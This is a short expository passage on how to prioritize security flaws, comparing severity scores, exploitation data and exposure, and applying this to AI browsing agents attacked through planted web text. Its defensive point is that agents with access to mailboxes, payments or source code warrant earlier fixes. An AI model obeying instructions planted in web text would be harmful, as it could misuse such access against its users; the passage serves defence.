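Scores still have an advantage because they exist on the day of publication, when there may be no evidence of attacks, and they let a company with thousands of flaws sort them in seconds. For most software, adding data about exploitation clearly improves on scores alone, since a Medium flaw that criminals use every day is more urgent than a Critical one that nobody has exploited.

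Exploitation data is much less helpful for browsing agents, because attacks that use planted web text appear to have no confirmed victims yet. A team that patched only what attackers had already exploited would leave these chains until last, and might do the same if it prioritized by severity score, because the individual flaws often score low.

Exposure is more promising, because a company can assess it before anyone has found a chain. The company could fix even minor flaws in agents that have access to staff mailboxes, payment systems or source code before fixing more severe ones in an agent that reads only public pages with no logins.
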